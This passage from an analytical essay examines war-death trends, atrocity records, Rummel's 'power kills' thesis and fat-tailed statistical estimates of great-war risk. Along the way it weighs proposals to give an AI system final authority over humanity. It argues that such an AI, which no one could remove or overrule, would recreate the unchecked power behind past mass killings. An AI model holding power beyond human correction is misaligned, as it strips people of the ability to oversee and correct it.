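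The recent rise is large by any of these measures. Rustad finds that state-based conflict killed more people in the five years from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty, so the average year was more than four times as deadly. The worst year was 2022, when wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine pushed deaths from all organised violence to about 310,000, according to *Organized Violence 1989–2023* (Davies, Engström and colleagues). *Trends in State-Based Armed Conflict, 1946–2022* (Obermeier, Strand and Berry, 2023) records more battle deaths in state-based conflict that year than in any since 1984.

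The long series of battle deaths barely reflects the Rwandan genocide of 1994, because UCDP classes it as one-sided violence. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) puts the death toll at some 800,000. That is about 14 for every 100,000 people then alive in the world. A similar slaughter in the 1950s or 1960s would barely show in the series either.

Few scholars deny that battle deaths have fallen since the Second World War. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* from Royal Holloway, University of London, reports that even the statisticians who criticize the idea that war is in decline accept this. They dispute whether the fall reflects a lasting change in the risk of war, a question that requires statistical tests to settle.

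### Deaths, or deaths per person?

All organised violence in 2025 killed 244,600 of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 3 per 100,000. That is lower than the world homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000. Pinker prefers such rates because they measure how likely a person living at a given time was to die by violence. On this view, war is one cause of death among others, and progress against it, like progress against heart disease, should be judged by deaths relative to population.

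In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset objects to dividing the size of wars by world population. Doing so assumes that everyone alive adds equally to the violence in every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Clauset finds little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Because population has grown so much over two centuries, the division will nearly always produce a decline, even if wars have not changed. Clauset accepts that rates per person have other uses, and that population probably has some effect on the size of wars.

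The same problem affects the number of wars. Some researchers divide that number by the number of pairs of countries that could fight each other. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945, which form 1,275 possible pairs, and now has 193, which form 18,528. Wars between states could have become fourteen times as common without raising the rate per pair.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller favoured a third option, dividing deaths by the population of the countries at war. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed about 1.2 of every 100,000 people in the world in 2025, but more than 50 of every 100,000 in the two countries. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter from an undergraduate course, compares four measures for wars between states from 1816 to 2014. Deaths per war show no trend in absolute terms, but they fall over time when divided by world population, by the population of the warring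 countries or by the size of their armed forces.

The rate of war deaths per person measures how likely someone is to die in a war. But the argument for control by AI is partly about how people behave, and births in peaceful countries lower the rate without making governments or rebels behave any better. A decline that appears only after dividing by population is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at avoiding war. The decline since the Korean War is stronger evidence because the total number of deaths has fallen too.

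Over longer periods, the trend can depend on which wars a dataset includes. The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) compares Correlates of War with Project Mars, a newer dataset that includes many wars outside Europe missing from the older one. In the Correlates of War data, wars broke out less often in the nineteenth century than in any later period, and soldiers died at about the same rate per head of world population as after 1950. In Project Mars, wars were most frequent in the nineteenth century, and the death rate was more than twice as high as after 1950. This disagreement alone is reason for a good deal of doubt about claims of a two-century trend.

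### Better medicine and fewer deaths

The fall in war deaths may exaggerate the decline in violence because medicine has improved, as the fall in homicide does. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made this case in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) and, with Paul Poast, in *War Is Not Over* (2019). For centuries, armies had about three wounded per soldier killed. The ratio for American forces is now close to ten to one because of antibiotics, blood transfusions, body armour and helicopters that can get the wounded to a hospital within an hour. Many other armies have improved as well.

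Better medicine can change which conflicts count as wars. Suppose that fighting kills or wounds 4,000 soldiers. If three are wounded for every death, 1,000 die, enough for the conflict to enter the Correlates of War list. If medicine raises the ratio to ten wounded for every death, about 364 die, and the fighting would have to kill or wound 11,000 soldiers to qualify. Fazal and Poast estimate that allowing for better medicine halves the decline in war casualties that Pinker described.

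One objection is that most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, and rebels rarely have good hospitals. Fazal and Poast reply that government armies fight in civil wars too, that aid organisations treat the wounded on all sides, and that foreign backers supply rebels with protective equipment, as Britain did in Syria. The evidence for this reply is thin. Media reports from Syria suggested that only about one person was wounded for each person killed. Fazal and Poast think the true number of wounded was much higher, but most wars have no reliable figures.

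When the number of wounded per death rises from three to ten, the share of casualties who die falls from a quarter to one in eleven, so the same fighting kills 2.75 times fewer people. If all of that improvement had come since the Korean War and reached everyone caught up in fighting, the 153,000 deaths of 2025 would have been about 420,000 with the older medicine, which is a rough upper limit. That would erase most of the fall in absolute deaths since the Korean War, though the death rate per person would still be only about a quarter of what it was. The real effect must be smaller, because civilians under bombardment seldom get the care that American soldiers do.

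The rise in war deaths since 2020 almost certainly reflects more fighting or more deliberate killing, because battlefield care did not suddenly get several times worse. A war between great powers could undo the gains in battlefield care, because evacuating the wounded by air depends on controlling the airspace.

Fazal reviewed the debate in *Is War in Decline?* (2025) and concluded that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but that war in general has not necessarily declined. Fazal argues that international norms, laws and institutions have affected how governments talk about war more than whether they fight. A government that wants to look law-abiding may avoid declaring war or seizing large territories but still send in its army. Fazal allows that treating war as shameful rather than glorious could make it rarer in the long run.

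### How few conflicts account for most of the deaths

The counts support the claim that organised killing has been much worse since 2020 than in the two decades before, but not the claim that people are becoming steadily more warlike. It is too early to tell whether the recent increase is the start of a long rise or another peak like those of the Korean and Vietnam wars.

Decisions by very few people also caused much of the violence in 2025. Russia's war in Ukraine and the massacres at El Fasher together accounted for about 63 per cent of all deaths from organised violence, while about 160 of the world's roughly 195 countries had no state-based conflict on their territory. This pattern is a poor fit for Huer's charge against humanity in general. It fits Neyman's proposal better, since a night watchman that had stopped one invasion and one paramilitary force would have prevented most of the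 year's deaths. However, anything else that had stopped a handful of leaders and commanders from ordering the attacks, or their soldiers from obeying, would have prevented the same deaths.

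## What does the record of atrocity show about concentrated power?

Since 1900, more people have probably died in deliberate killings of civilians and prisoners than in combat. Rulers whom nobody could vote out or overrule were responsible for most of the largest killings. Scholars disagree about how many people died and how far unchecked power explains the killings.

### What counts as genocide or mass killing

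The UN Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. It leaves out people killed for their politics, because the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included political groups. To cover such killings, the political scientist Barbara Harff uses the term "politicide" in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), meaning a sustained policy of destroying a group because of its political opposition. Neither term requires a large number of deaths. Harff classes the persecution of Iran's Baha'is under Ayatollah Khomeini as genocide, although it killed only about 900 people.

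Researchers usually define mass killing by the number of people killed. A common definition requires that agents of a state deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians from a distinct group. UCDP's category of one-sided violence requires only 25 civilian deaths in a year and no proof that the killers wanted to destroy a group.

The broadest term is "democide", which the political scientist R. J. Rummel coined for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. It includes massacres, executions without trial, deaths in labour camps, deliberate famines and the indiscriminate bombing of cities. Rummel also counts rebels and warlords as governments if they control territory.

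These choices can change a death toll severalfold. In a later assessment of Rummel's work, Harff counts about 5.5 million victims of Nazi genocide if the term covers only people killed for their ethnic, national or religious identity. Rummel's figure for Nazi democide is almost 21 million.

Scholars studying the same war can also disagree about what the killers intended. Harff's list includes all of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, with 400,000 to 600,000 victims. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, looked for evidence that an armed force intended to destroy a particular group or make it fear for its survival. They found only two qualifying massacres in those sixteen years, both in 1965.

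### Is a famine a killing?

The largest disagreement is about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. The state forced peasants into communes and took their grain, and tens of millions starved. Econlib (2011) quotes the historian Frank Dikötter's estimate of at least 45 million deaths above the normal rate between 1958 and 1962. He thinks at least 2.5 million of the victims were probably beaten or tortured to death. Harff's list has only one Chinese episode from those years, with 65,000 victims in 1959, so it leaves out the famine.

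Rummel also left the famine out at first, because he believed Mao's policy was disastrous but not murder. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005), he explains that he had thought Mao was misled. In his account, local managers afraid of missing their quotas exaggerated the harvest, and senior officials exported food they wrongly thought was surplus. When investigators reported mass starvation, the party began importing food.

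Rummel changed his mind and added 38 million deaths to his total after reading a biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which argues that Mao knew about the starvation from the beginning and didn't care. This large addition depends on a single judgement about Mao's state of mind, and many historians dispute the book's portrait of him.

The famine belongs in an assessment of dictatorship, although a count of murders can defensibly leave it out. Even on the more charitable account, millions of people died because officials were too frightened to tell the truth.

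### The totals since 1900

The main estimates are so far apart mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | Type of killing | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, original estimate | Democide | 1900–1987 | almost 170 million |
| Rummel's revised estimate | Democide, with the Chinese famine and more colonial killing | 20th century | 262 million |
| Charles Anderton, cited by Butcher and colleagues | Genocide and mass killing of civilians | since 1900 | more than 84 million |
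| Harff | Genocide and politicide | 1945–2001 | 12 to 22 million |
| Uppsala University | One-sided violence | 2025 only | about 76,500 |

The estimates of battle deaths are much closer together. Rummel, in *20th Century Democide*, compares his 170 million with about 38.5 million battle deaths, a ratio of more than four to one. Anderton's figures are 84 million civilians and 36 million combatants, or about 2.3 to one. The ratio is therefore very uncertain, but by either estimate more people died from deliberate killing than in combat.

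Some of these victims did not live under the government that killed them. Nazi Germany killed mostly people in countries it had invaded, and Rummel counts the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities as democide. But the Soviet Union, China under Mao and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge killed mainly their own people, often in peacetime, so counts of battle deaths leave out most of the people those governments killed.

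The worst atrocities happened before 1980. Fifteen regimes account for about 151 million of the 170 million deaths in Rummel's estimate, and Stalin, Mao and Hitler ruled the three deadliest. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group set up at the request of American policymakers, maintains the list of genocides and politicides that Harff developed. The number of new cases rose over the second half of the twentieth century, but by the end of 2001 such killing continued in only two countries, Sudan and Angola, the fewest in 30 years. Butcher and colleagues found that targeted mass killings peaked in 1992, fell, and became more common again from 2011, although the recent ones have tended to kill fewer people than earlier ones.

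UCDP recorded the most deaths from one-sided violence in 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. It recorded 76,500 in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024 and the most since 1994, Rustad reports. A record number of governments and armed groups attacked civilians in 2025. In NPR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians*, UCDP's Therése Pettersson mentioned massacres by Syria's government and violence against protesters in Tanzania. But most of the increase in deaths came from El Fasher.

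### The massacre at El Fasher

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured the city in late October 2025 after an 18-month siege. RSF fighters then massacred civilians, mainly from the Zaghawa and Fur peoples. Nathaniel Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee cites a UN finding that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days. Raymond directs a Yale laboratory that studies satellite images of war zones. The laboratory estimates that the RSF may have killed as many as 60,000 people in October and November, based partly on more than 150 piles that look like clusters of bodies. The RSF spent months burning and burying the dead, so a full count may never be possible.

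If the higher estimate is right, the rest of the world had about 16,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, not much more than the world total for 2024. Neither number includes people who starved during the siege.

Investigators have classified the massacre differently, but UCDP's figure doesn't depend on which classification is correct. Amnesty International called it ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, according to allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026). The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) found "hallmarks of genocide" in February. In July it concluded that the campaign amounted to genocide, according to ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF* (2026).

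El Fasher is probably the best recent case for a world enforcer. In July 2023, Raymond warned members of the UN Security Council that the RSF would probably attack the city, and asked them to send a UN brigade from neighbouring South Sudan before the roads dried out. His laboratory published nearly 70 reports during the siege. Governments knew of the danger but did not send a force to stop it.

The UN mission said the atrocities became so severe because the perpetrators acted with impunity, according to Ahram Online's *RSF atrocities in Sudan's El-Fasher bear 'hallmarks of genocide'*. The Sudanese journalist Eisa Dafallah (2026) writes in *A Genocide Was Committed in Sudan's El Fasher* that a year later nobody had been held to account. The RSF was not an all-powerful government, so the massacre shows that killers can escape accountability when the state is too weak as well as when it is too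 strong. An enforcer strong enough to make up for a state's weakness would also need to be held to account.

### Rummel's thesis that power kills

Rummel thought that power was the main cause of mass killing, and wrote that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". He argued that the more freely rulers can act on their own wishes, the more likely they are to make war and murder their subjects. By his count, totalitarian governments killed about 138 million people between 1900 and 1987, while democracies caused about 1 per cent of the killing.

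His explanation is that a free society divides people's loyalties. A citizen may belong to a church, a union and a political party that want different things, which makes it hard for supporters of any one cause to take over the state. Officials who planned a massacre would need many others to cooperate, and any of them might tell a journalist. Over time people also get used to losing arguments and elections without turning to violence.

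Democracies have killed large numbers of foreigners, including Filipinos during the American conquest and German civilians in the Second World War. Rummel argues that these cases support his thesis because governments hid what they were doing. British ministers, for example, told the House of Commons that bombers were attacking military targets when the policy was to destroy workers' homes. His point is fair for the bombing of Germany, but it also makes his thesis harder to refute, since he can treat any killing by a democracy as a case that escaped democratic control.

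Rummel's numbers are the weakest part of his work. Harff says he nearly always chose figures close to the highest estimates, though she credits him with publishing the full ranges. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's estimates for communist Yugoslavia and found that they relied largely on hearsay and highly biased authors, and were much too high to fit the country's demographic data.

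Dulić also objects to Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Estimates can't fall below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. If a government killed 50,000 people and published estimates run from 20,000 to 500,000, the midpoint is 260,000, more than five times the true number.

Errors of this kind could greatly change the total without reversing the comparison. If Rummel's figure for totalitarian governments were double the true number, those governments would still have killed about 69 million people, more than thirty times his figure for democracies.

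Harff also criticizes Rummel for treating a tendency as a law. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when government death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected supporters of a Marxist rebellion in 1989 and 1990. Harff calls power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" and gives more weight to ideology in the largest killings. She also says that, as far as she knows, Rummel never tested his thesis statistically. That seems unfair, because *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) reports a quantitative analysis in which a regime's power explained democide best, followed by war and rebellion, while ethnic diversity and economic development explained less.

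### Statistical tests of the thesis

Later researchers have mostly found that war and political upheaval matter at least as much as the type of government. Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) found that civil war was the most consistent predictor of genocide and politicide, and that upheavals that gave leaders an opportunity to destroy their opponents predicted such killing better than concentrated power did.

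Harff (2003) examined why only some crises end in mass murder, using 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or politicide. The odds were 3.5 times as high under autocracies as under full or partial democracies. They were also more than twice as high where the rulers' ideology justified persecuting or eliminating a category of people, where the rulers came mainly from an ethnic minority, where the country had little foreign trade, or where there had been an earlier genocide. Recent upheaval also increased the odds.

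In Harff's model, a country in crisis with none of these six risk factors has about a 3 per cent chance of genocide or politicide. Autocracy alone raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and all six together raise it to 90 per cent. The model identified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides, but it also gave 25 false alarms, so only about half of the crises it flagged led to either.

The study may understate the value of democracy because it covers only countries already in crisis, and Harff notes that full democracies rarely reach that point. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, fall into crisis more often than autocracies do, and failed attempts to democratise contributed to the massacres in Rwanda and Burundi. Holding elections in a fragile country is therefore not a reliable way to prevent mass killing.

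The results also depend on the dataset. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, ran the same kind of analysis on Rummel's data and on the list of genocides and politicides. The type of government generally had a significant effect on when democide began, but not on when genocide or politicide did.

Butcher and colleagues separate killing by governments from killing by other armed groups, which helps to explain some of the disagreement. In their results, the odds that a government would begin a targeted mass killing were about 73 per cent lower in electoral democracies than in closed autocracies, which is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This seems to contradict their statement that the type of government has no significant association with killing by governments. The estimate for liberal democracies, which have stronger legal checks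 on their rulers, is so extreme and imprecise that the sample probably contains no targeted mass killing begun by the government of a liberal democracy.

Non-state groups show the opposite pattern. The odds that one would begin a targeted mass killing were about nine times as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies. These associations do not prove cause, but they fit a narrower version of Rummel's thesis. Checks on rulers seem to make rulers less likely to commit mass murder but to do little to stop militias and rebels.

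### Rulers whom nobody could remove

This record proves how cruel people can be, and someone who argues for control by AI can cite it for that. But human nature cannot explain why Germany's government murdered millions of people in the early 1940s and none in the 1950s, because the Germans of the 1950s were largely the same people living under different institutions.

Many of the worst rulers also stopped killing only when forced to. Allied armies ended Hitler's rule, a Vietnamese invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's, and Idi Amin's killings in Uganda ended with his overthrow in 1979. Nobody could remove by force an AI system that was stronger than every army, so giving it final authority would, in this respect, recreate the condition under which human rulers did the most harm.

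Supporters of a handover can reply that the danger came from the rulers' motives, which a machine need not share. Dictators kill because they fear losing power, hate some group or want to remake society. Harff's research supports part of this reply, since many governments turned to mass murder when rebels threatened them. Sri Lanka's government let its death squads act without restraint when the rebels were close to winning. An AI system that no rebel could defeat would have less reason to be afraid, and it would not belong to any ethnic group.

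The rejoinder is that these societies needed correction from outside, whatever the ruler's motives, and lacked it. The Great Leap Forward is the clearest example. Mao wanted China to catch up with the West, an ordinary aim for a government. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* reports that when critics challenged him over the famine at a party conference in 1959, he purged them, and officials returned to the provinces and pushed his policies harder. Even in Rummel's later and darker account, Mao was still trying to take more food from the peasants when a meeting of 7,000 senior party members overruled him. Whether Mao was mistaken or callous, earlier correction would have saved millions of lives.

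An AI system might avoid Mao's mistake of relying on frightened officials for harvest figures, because it could measure the harvest itself. But better information would help only if the system had the right goals. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could count exactly how many people were suffering and still have no reason to stop. The people affected would then need a way to overrule it.

This objection is strongest against Huer's judge and executioner, which nobody could overrule. Neyman's system would be safer because the governments behind it could correct it, but they would need consensus, so a single government that benefited from its mistakes could block any correction.

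## How can a risk dominated by a few enormous wars be estimated?

Researchers estimate the risk of an enormous war by fitting a curve to the sizes of past wars and using it to calculate how often a war of a given size should happen. If the risk has stayed the same since 1823, there is a roughly 40 per cent chance per century of a war between states that kills as many people in battle as the Second World War did. That estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself.

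Wars vary enormously in size. In the Correlates of War list, the median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues note in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The 38 wars between states since 1946 together killed about 3.5 million people, roughly a fifth of the Second World War's toll.

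### Richardson's law

The statistical study of war sizes goes back to the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who found two patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. Wars seemed to begin at random, with the same chance of a new one each year. Their sizes followed a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which the chance that a war exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power. Scholars now call this second pattern Richardson's law.

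Clauset tested both patterns on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the chance that such a war kills more than *x* people in battle is proportional to *x*^-0.53. On this curve, about 30 per cent of those wars should exceed ten times that threshold, 9 per cent a hundred times and 2.6 per cent a thousand times, or 7 million battle deaths.

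To check the fit, Clauset generated artificial lists of wars from the power law. About 78 per cent of them matched it less closely than the real wars did, so the power law is a plausible description of the record. But 51 wars are too few to rule out similar curves that fall faster at sizes beyond any war on record.

Both sides of the debate about the decline of war accept that the distribution of war deaths has a fat tail. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes Pinker, the best-known believer in the decline, as saying that a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

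### Why averages settle slowly or never

For most quantities, an average becomes more reliable as data accumulate. With a power law, this depends on the exponent in the chance of exceeding *x*. If the exponent is above 2, the average settles as usual. If it is between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly, because rare, enormous values keep shifting it. If it is 1 or less, the average never settles, because the mean is infinite.

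Clauset's exponent of 0.53 is well below 1. Wars ten times as deadly are about 70 per cent rarer, so in total they kill about three times as many people. A longer list of wars does not make the average more reliable, because it will probably include an even larger war. Doubling the number of wars would typically raise the average death toll by about 85 per cent.

Clauset illustrates the effect by imagining that the heights of Americans follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see very short people for a long time and could easily conclude that giants did not exist.

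### Reconciling the two main estimates

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) is the best-known study of a longer period. It covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Its list is much broader than Clauset's because it includes civil wars and civilian deaths, sometimes including deaths from famine, and counts the regimes of Stalin and Mao as conflicts. Its central estimate for the Second World War is 73 million deaths.

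Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53, and Cirillo and Taleb report a shape parameter, written ξ, of about 1.5. The two numbers look almost identical, but they measure different things:

- Clauset's 1.53 describes the density, which is how common wars of about size *x* are. Adding up all the wars larger than *x* lowers the exponent by one, so the chance of exceeding *x* falls as *x*^-0.53.
- In Cirillo and Taleb's convention, the exponent for exceeding *x* is 1 divided by ξ. A ξ of 1.5 means that the chance falls roughly as *x*^-0.67 once *x* is large.

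Cirillo and Taleb's tail is therefore somewhat thinner, though the gap is within the margin of error. Clauset's estimate of 0.53 has an uncertainty of 0.07 either way, and adding twice that would raise it to 0.67. Both exponents are below 1, so both imply an infinite mean unless something limits the size of a war.

Other datasets give similar results. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports density exponents of 1.54 for PRIO's data, 1.63 for Correlates of War and 1.64 for UCDP. It also reports about 1.51 for deaths in earthquakes and wildfires, and 1.65 for storms. The fat tail in war deaths is not evidence that humans are especially drawn to destruction, since deaths from earthquakes have nearly the same tail.

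The mean size of a war cannot be infinite. If Clauset's curve continued forever, it would imply a chance of about 1.7 per cent per century of a war with more battle deaths than the 8.2 billion people now alive. The curve must therefore start to fall faster at some point, and Cirillo and Taleb's method is a way to model that.

### How the shadow mean works

Cirillo and Taleb call the average implied by their fitted curve, with a limit imposed, the shadow mean. They contrast it with the sample mean, which is simply the average of the conflicts on their list. The calculation has five steps:

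1. **Rescale the deaths.** They convert each toll to the same share of the 2015 world population, which was 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become about 228 million. The 13 million deaths attributed to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China become about 390 million.
2. **Set a cap.** No war can kill more people than exist, so the cap is 7.2 billion.
3. **Stretch the scale to remove the cap.** If *Y* is the rescaled toll, *H* the cap and *L* the smallest toll included, the new value is *Z* = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)]. This hardly changes ordinary wars, but it moves the cap to infinity. A toll of 228 million becomes 232 million, 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion.
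4. **Fit the tail.** They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the stretched tolls. For rescaled tolls above 145,000, ξ is 1.59.
5. **Transform back.** Reversing the stretch puts every possible toll below 7.2 billion again. The average is now finite.

The sample mean is usually too low for a fat-tailed distribution, because most samples are missing the rare giants that would raise it. Cirillo and Taleb put the shadow mean at 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample mean, depending on the smallest conflict included:

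| Smallest rescaled toll included | Sample mean | Shadow mean | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.88 |
| 145,000 | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.08 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.5 million | 65.5 million | 1.85 |

These ratios are not reliable to the second decimal place. The two means in the bottom row actually give a ratio of 1.66. For the 145,000 threshold, putting the published parameters into the published formula gives a shadow mean of about 31 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean. Using the original death tolls instead of rescaled ones, Cirillo and Taleb find that the sample mean is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 7.5. It is still reasonable to conclude that the historical average understates the danger, perhaps by half.

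The shadow mean is the average size of a conflict that has passed the threshold, so it doesn't measure how often such conflicts begin. It also shouldn't be read as a forecast for the next one, since most would kill far fewer people than the average.

### How reliable is the long record?

Many of the old death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb say that even 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians inferred the toll from a fall in the number of people Chinese tax officials counted, but the rebellion may also have left fewer officials to count them.

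Cirillo and Taleb tested whether such errors matter. They drew tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and ξ barely changed. They also refitted the curve 100,000 times, leaving out up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold each time, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of the fits. When they used only conflicts since 1500, 504 of the 565, ξ fell slightly to 1.41 on the original tolls. Exaggerating every toll by the same factor would not change ξ.

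These tests handle random errors and missing wars well, but not a consistent bias. If chroniclers exaggerated the largest wars more than smaller ones, the tail would look fatter than it was, and resampling the same exaggerated figures would not reveal the bias.

Historians also count separate wars as one. The "Mongol invasions" cover many campaigns over more than a century, and the Hundred Years' War had long pauses. Merging wars this way creates a few enormous conflicts, mostly in the distant past. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, but saw no reason to choose 25 years over 17. They treat merging as another kind of imprecise data. This only partly addresses the problem, because varying the toll of a merged conflict does not split it into separate wars. The similar result in the data since 1500 is better evidence that merging did not create the fat tail.

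*Statistics of War Casualties* (Mokhov, 2019), a bachelor's thesis that Cirillo supervised, repeated the exercise with newly collected data for 768 to 2019. It estimated ξ at about 1.3 for conflicts with more than 70,000 deaths. But for the deadliest 5 per cent, ξ was 1.04 with a standard error of 0.47, so the true value could easily be below 1, in which case the mean would be finite even without a cap. The check is also only partly independent, because both studies used tolls compiled by the same amateur historian, Matthew White.

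The largest weakness is that the curve extends far beyond the evidence. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the deadliest conflict on their list relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive. In their published fit, roughly 60 per cent of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share, though these would make up only about one in 200 of those above the threshold. The list contains no conflicts this deadly, so the data can't show whether the curve is right about them.

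A defender of the method can reply that ignoring these conflicts also means assuming that the worst war so far is about the worst possible. No conflict since the Three Kingdoms has killed as large a share of the world's people, but the Second World War killed almost twice as many people, 73 million against 38 million by Cirillo and Taleb's figures. This is a good reason to take the tail seriously, though its exact shape remains a guess.

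### The chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War

If a new war between states starts every 1.91 years on average, there would be about 52 in a century. Only one of the 95 recorded wars was as deadly as the Second World War, namely that war itself, so the simplest assumption is that each new war has a 1 in 95 chance of being as deadly. The chance that none of the 52 is that deadly is (94/95)^52, or 0.58, so the chance of at least one is about 0.42.

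The fitted curve gives a slightly lower answer. Of the 95 wars, 51 had at least 7,061 deaths. The Second World War was about 2,356 times that size, and the curve implies that a fraction 2,356^-0.53, or 0.016, of wars above 7,061 deaths become that large. Multiplying 51/95 by 0.016 gives each new war about a 1 in 114 chance of reaching that size, which makes the risk over a century 0.37. Clauset reports 0.43 from simulations.

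The three answers are close together, but that is not a good guide to their accuracy, because they come from the same wars. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions, with 52 wars per century and the threshold of 7,061 deaths throughout:

| Assumption | Chance per war | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| One in 95, as recorded | 1 in 95 | 42% |
| Fitted curve, exponent 0.53 | 1 in 114 | 37% |
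| Curve refitted without the Second World War | 1 in 151 | 29% |
| Exponent 0.46 (fatter tail) | 1 in 66 | 55% |
| Exponent 0.60 (thinner tail) | 1 in 197 | 23% |
| Exponent 0.67 (as in Cirillo and Taleb's fit) | 1 in 338 | 14% |

The simple count depends entirely on the Second World War. Without it, the estimated risk would be zero, and with one more war of that size it would be 67 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for an event that happened once in 95 wars runs from about 1 in 3,750 to 1 in 17 per war, which gives a risk of between 1 and 95 per cent over 52 wars.

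Fitting a curve reduces this dependence because all 51 larger wars help to determine its slope. Removing the Second World War therefore lowers the fitted estimate only from 37 to 29 per cent. However, the fit requires assuming that wars with tens of thousands of deaths are informative about wars with tens of millions.

Cirillo and Taleb's longer record allows a rough comparison, though it also counts civilian deaths. Conflicts with at least 50 million deaths began 345 years apart on average, which implies a risk of about 25 per cent per century. Rescaling death tolls to the modern population shortens the average gap to 104 years and raises the risk to 62 per cent. Whether to rescale therefore matters more than most of the statistical refinements.

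All these calculations assume that wars begin as often as they did over the period studied and are as likely to become enormous. That may have changed since 1945, and nuclear weapons could have made great wars rarer and deadlier.

The assumptions matter even more for larger wars. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* describes how Clauset extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. With an exponent of 0.53, such a war would happen about once in 1,900 years, a risk of about 5 per cent per century. An exponent of 0.67 lowers the risk to about 1 per cent. No army has ever been large enough to lose a billion soldiers, so that toll would require a kind of war that is not in the data.

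Someone arguing for control by AI can defend the claim that another war on the scale of the Second World War is a serious possibility if conditions have not changed. That is a strong reason to look for ways to prevent one. But humanity recovered from the Second World War, so the 40 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that people will destroy themselves, and the sizes of past wars are not enough on their own to estimate that chance.

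### How small wars become enormous

Richardson's law describes the sizes of wars but doesn't explain them. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that the law implies catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different, statistically, from smaller ones. If so, the same process might produce both.

Clauset and colleagues looked for that process in PRIO's yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. A war's length explains surprisingly little of its size. The conflict between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million.

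One study measured escalation in civil wars by dividing each year's deaths by the previous year's. Among 1,415 such ratios from 188 wars, deaths were about as likely to grow by a given factor as to shrink by it. In each additional year of war, there was about a 10 per cent chance that deaths would roughly double and about a 1 per cent chance that they would grow tenfold or more. Recorded deaths did not change in 44 per cent of cases, partly because the dataset often spreads a conflict's total evenly over several years.

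These ordinary changes produce a fat tail because they multiply. Suppose that a war kills 10,000 people in its first year. The total is 1.11 million if deaths grow tenfold in each of the next two years, and 11,100 if they shrink tenfold each year instead. The two paths are equally likely when escalation is symmetrical, but one war kills a hundred times as many people as the other. Totals would vary far less if deaths rose or fell by a fixed number each year.

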